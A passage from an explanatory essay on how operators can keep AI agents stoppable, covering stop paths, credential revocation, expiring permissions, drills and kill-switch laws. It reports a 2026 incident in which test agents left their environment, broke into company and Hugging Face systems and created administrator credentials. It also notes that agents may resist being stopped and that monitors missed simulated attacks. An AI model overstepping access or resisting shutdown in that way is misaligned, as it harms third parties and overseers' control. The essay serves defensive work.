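Under this pressure, people defeat some safeguards more often than others. In the DGUV survey, 45.4% of respondents thought that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as a gate that must be shut before the machine will run. Only 14.9% thought the same of the group that includes light barriers, which stop a machine when a hand or body breaks a beam. According to DGUV, this is because people find these devices less of a hindrance. A worker has to open and close a gate many times a day, but notices a light barrier only when reaching into the danger zone.

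The comparison is limited because the survey records opinions at one time and does not follow any device over the years. A light barrier may also simply be harder to bypass than a gate switch. But the result is what the common mechanism predicts, since people have little reason to remove a safeguard that causes little daily inconvenience.

The train brake is a better example of a stop that has lasted. Trains still rely on the continuous brakes that Congress required in 1893. Drivers use them at ordinary stops as well as in emergencies, so they are likely to notice a weak brake before an emergency. If a railway removed the brakes to save money, its trains could no longer stop normally at stations. In the usual air-brake design, a loss of pressure in the pipe that runs along the train applies the brakes, so a burst hose stops the train.

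## Practices and laws for keeping AI agents stoppable

Programmers can build software whose emergency stop is used routinely. *Crash-Only Software* (2003), by George Candea and Armando Fox, proposed programs with no orderly shutdown. Operators would stop such a program by killing it from outside, and it would always start by running its recovery routine. Every ordinary update would then use the emergency stop, so people would soon notice if it broke.

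A crash-only program keeps nothing important in its own memory. A crash-only agent harness would record each command in a separate database before carrying it out, and add the result afterwards. If someone killed the harness, a new copy could read the database to find where the work had stopped. Recording adds a little time to every step, though usually much less than the model takes to choose an action. Candea and Fox measured several systems that restarted faster after a crash than after an orderly shutdown.

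A program that recovers well from crashes will also recover from a deliberate stop, as OpenClaw's interrupted sub-agents can. Whoever stops an agent therefore needs to mark its task in the database as stopped on purpose, and the recovery routine has to leave marked tasks alone. If the routine can't read the mark, it should wait for a person.

### Half-finished work

Killing an agent halfway through a job can cause errors. Suppose an agent is moving 40 items between two warehouses in a company's stock records, and someone kills it after it subtracts them from the first warehouse but before it adds them to the second. The records are now 40 items short. A database transaction prevents this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none does.

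Long jobs need several transactions. An agent that corrects 10,000 customer records in a single transaction loses all that work if someone stops it just before the end. If it saves its changes after every 100 records, it loses at most the last 100. But stopping it partway then leaves some records corrected and others not, so it also needs to note how far it got.

A transaction usually can't cover other companies' systems. If an agent books a hotel and a train, the harness needs a compensating step to reverse each booking. After a stop, a clean-up program would cancel both, perhaps for $30 in fees. Nothing can fully reverse an email that people have read, so the agent should send any invitations last.

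The clean-up program should be ordinary software that works from the agent's log, because the agent may be what went wrong. It also needs its own credentials, since the operator may just have revoked the agent's. If the log records a payment but no result, the program has to check with the bank whether the payment went through, which is easier if every payment has a unique number.

Preparing these steps for every kind of action is a lot of work, but it makes people more willing to stop the agent. In the earlier refund agent example, cutting the cost of a stop from $500 to $50 means that stopping at once is justified when the chance of a real fault is at least about 1%, rather than 9%.

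### A stop path outside the agent's reach

An agent's operator needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the agent, its harness or the computers it can control. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI still shut the agents down, but they might have been able to interfere with a stop that relied on those systems.

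In a company, an independent stop path means separate administrator accounts, a separate network connection and an emergency login that works when the main one fails. The company has to pay for these and secure them, because anyone who steals the emergency login can shut the business down. Staff rarely use them, so faults can go unnoticed.

An individual may already have a way to stop an agent without going through the agent itself. If Summer Yue's mail provider let her disconnect outside programs, she could have revoked OpenClaw's access from her phone.

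### Revoking credentials and computing power

Revoking an agent's credentials stops it at the services it uses, regardless of what the model writes next. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that works this way. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The narrower options make a stop less disruptive. The company says its kill order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's own claim.

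A service that checks credentials only at login may let an open session continue after someone revokes them. An agent may also have credentials that its operator never issued. OpenAI reports that its agents used credentials other people had accidentally exposed on the internet, and that some agents were able to create new administrator credentials. Revoking only the credentials OpenAI had given them would not have cut off all their access.

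Cutting off a model's computing power stops it however many credentials its agents have collected. OpenAI did this on 25 July, when it halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. This is a blunter measure because it also ends the model's useful work. It does not stop programs that agents have already started on other people's computers. OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, which OpenAI could not simply switch off.

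### Permission that expires

Revocation works only if the command gets through. The alternative is to give an agent permission for a short time and keep renewing it, so that the agent stops if the renewals do. Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds, the harness checks it before starting an action, and an action can last up to 30 seconds. If an operator stops the renewals just after one has gone through, and the agent starts a long action just before the permission expires, the agent runs on for:

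60 + 30 = 90 seconds

This helps most when there are many copies, because any copy that misses a stop command still stops within 90 seconds.

The 30-second limit on actions matters as much as the permission. OpenClaw once let background commands run for up to 30 minutes, so with the same 60-second permission, its work could have continued for 31 minutes. The services an agent uses can prevent this by checking the permission at every request. They can also enforce the expiry more reliably than the harness, which might skip the check if it is faulty.

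A longer permission survives more of these faults but lets a harmful agent run for longer. Suppose the renewal service fails for five minutes ten times a year. Once a year, the refund agent also develops a fault that loses $1,000 a minute, and only the expiry stops it. In the worst case, the yearly cost is:

| Permission lasts | Longest run after renewals stop | Cost if each needless halt costs $500 | Cost if each needless halt costs $6,000 |
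|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 40 seconds | $5,700 | $60,700 |
| 60 seconds | 90 seconds | $6,500 | $61,500 |
| 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| 1 hour | 60.5 minutes | $60,500 | $60,500 |

The 60-second permission is cheaper than the ten-minute one only if a needless halt costs less than $900, so a company that makes halts expensive will be tempted to lengthen its permissions. The ten-second permission looks slightly better than the 60-second one at $500 a halt, but it would also expire during shorter interruptions that the example leaves out.

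Whatever renews the permission should first check what the agent has been doing. A program that renews it automatically every minute protects against missed stop commands, but not against an agent deleting the wrong files. The program could refuse to renew if the agent had exceeded a limit on spending or deletions. The system could also require a person to renew the permission every few hours, which would bring back the pause that Claude Code lost when it stopped waiting for approval. Asking a person every minute would soon produce the same approval fatigue.

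In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested something similar for hardware, with AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to such chips would also have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips included the mechanism.

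### A record of everything that is running

Nobody can confirm that an agent has stopped unless they know what it started. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the family of research models behind the incident was shut down. Six days later, they shut down another low-traffic version of the model that they had since identified. OpenAI had every reason to be thorough and still missed a version, so a list of what is running that someone compiles during an emergency is probably not good enough.

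A better method is to make registration a condition of doing any work. When an agent starts a sub-agent, a background process or a scheduled task, the harness records the new task's parent, its purpose and a way to stop it, then gives it its own credential. An unregistered sub-agent has no credential and can do little unless its parent shares one. Separate credentials also let an operator stop one task without stopping the rest. Many of OpenAI's research workloads had shared a single credential for one internal service, and the company removed that credential from new workloads in early July.

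Keeping the record adds a step whenever an agent delegates work, and the record can still be wrong. An operator can check it against the activity that other services log. If the record lists 40 running tasks but the model provider's bill shows requests from 43, someone needs to find the other three.

### Live drills

A drill is the best way to find out whether the whole stop path works. The operator could start a harmless agent on the live system and have it launch two sub-agents, a long script, and a scheduled task, all writing the time to a file once a second. Someone then gives the stop command. The last entry in the file shows how long the stop took, and any new entry after a restart shows that something has resumed.

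How often to do this depends on how often the stop breaks. A probe in a reservoir might last 50 years, but developers change an agent's software every few weeks, and any change could damage its stop path. Suppose this happens twice a year on average and nobody notices until the next drill. The λT / 2 approximation for Taum Sauk's probes is too rough when faults are this frequent, but the exact formula gives the average share of the time that the stop is broken:

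1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If the stop breaks at an average rate of λ = 2 times a year, it is broken 57% of the time with yearly drills, 8% with monthly drills and 2% with weekly drills. A drill after every release would do better still, because releases are the usual cause of the breakage.

Drills interrupt work and can cause an outage if the stop is faulty, so operators should start with a few machines at a quiet hour. Staff need the practice too, which is why Cloudflare's 2026 drill involved more than 200 of them.

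### How agents differ from older machines

Unlike a pump or an order router, a model may treat a stop as an obstacle to its task, so drills should include agents that resist being stopped.

Agents are, however, easier to test than physical equipment. AmerenUE could not have let its reservoir rise to the top of the wall every week to see whether the pumps stopped. An agent's operator can copy the agent, give it fake files and stop it 3,000 times overnight. If every stop works, the operator can be fairly confident that the stop fails less than once in 1,000 attempts under those conditions. The live system may still differ from the copy, so these tests can't replace drills.

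Restarting an agent is also much easier than refilling a reservoir, and an agent, unlike an airliner, carries no passengers, so operators can tolerate far more false alarms. Logging is easier too, since a harness can record every command an agent runs. But agents are so easy to copy and restart that operators can lose count of them or find a stopped one running again.

### When staff are unsure

Good tools don't help if people choose not to use them. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to agents taking a test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

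Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI has since changed how staff respond to worrying activity. Under the new procedure, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Pausing by default is an improvement, but I am not sure it would have changed the decision in June. That alert was correct, because the agents were doing something they should not have been. The staff knew this and apparently thought it did not matter enough. Under the new rule, people who want a test to continue could reason the same way and record a true alert as a false alarm.

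The procedure allows up to an hour between detection and a pause. OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to go from one of Hugging Face's servers to controlling several groups of them, so an hour might have been fast enough there, but it would be too slow for an agent that deletes a database in seconds. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and Axios reports that it ultimately wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would remove the human delay but make false alarms more disruptive.

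Detection remains a weak point. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which Fortune notes is not always an accurate guide to its goals. When Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed half of them in all ten tests and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios. A cap on spending or deletions can stop an agent even if no monitor has flagged it.

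### What companies promise and document

In their published safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to delaying or withholding the development or release of some models. But according to Perez, none of these frameworks provides for stopping a model that is already running.

Many agent products don't clearly offer a way to stop the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. Only 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n) ran autonomously with no documented stop. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the agent from use.

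Staufer and colleagues found documented stops for 20 of 30 products but did not test whether they worked. Some of the other ten may have had undocumented stops, and products have changed since. But a stop that a customer can't find in the documentation is unlikely to be much use in an emergency.

### What the laws require

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement on stopping AI systems. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies order a suspension.

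The stop button requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponing it came into force six days before that date, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply.

The proposed US law is narrower but gives the government more power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, he would have to introduce it again.

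| | AI Kill Switch Act | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee | Law, applying from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| Systems covered | Those that took over $100 million of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Those in high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing |
| Required stop | Halting the model, cutting off some or all users, and shutting the system down | A stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state |
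| Who can use or order it | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a serious incident | The person overseeing the system |

Both would leave out many of the agents in the earlier cases. An agent that tidies an inbox is not normally a high-risk use under the EU's law. The US bill would apply to the large company that supplies the model, so it would not give someone like Yue a better way to stop the program on her own computer.

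The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) may not cover the breach that prompted it. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. This exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill also covers only technology that companies make available to others, and OpenAI did not offer customers the research model mainly responsible for the breach.

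A government order would probably come too late to stop a fast-moving agent. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary would have to consult two other officials before ordering a shutdown. The order would be more useful against a company that could stop its system but refuses to, since defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the government would still rely on private companies to carry out the shutdown.

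Perez explains that under the EU's law, public authorities can take a system off the market, and businesses that use one must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The law gives no public authority the power to press the stop button, and Article 14 does not specify who within a business may order a halt, or on what evidence.

### Whether anyone has to test the stop

The US bill would require companies to "maintain" the ability to shut a system down, but not to test it before an emergency. Government inspectors would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. The Department of Homeland Security would have to publish standards for shutdowns within 180 days. These could recommend drills, but the standards would be voluntary.

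Another clause excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This has some merit, because a company that finds during a drill that its stop is broken can repair it without fear of a fine. But the 30 days begin only when the company discovers the defect, so a company that never holds drills could leave its stop broken for years before the deadline period started.

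The EU's law goes somewhat further. Article 14 doesn't mention testing, but Article 9 requires makers to test high-risk systems before sale against the Act's technical requirements, which include the stop. Makers must also monitor whether their systems still comply after sale. Neither duty clearly requires anyone to test the stop regularly on a live system. A test before sale can't catch a stop that fails later. The Taum Sauk probes, for example, would have passed a test when they were new.

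The forthcoming EU standards could fill this gap by specifying how often drills must be run and what each one must cover, including sub-agents, background work and scheduled tasks. EU trading firms already have to test their kill functionality every year, but a yearly test would be too infrequent for agents whose software changes every few weeks.
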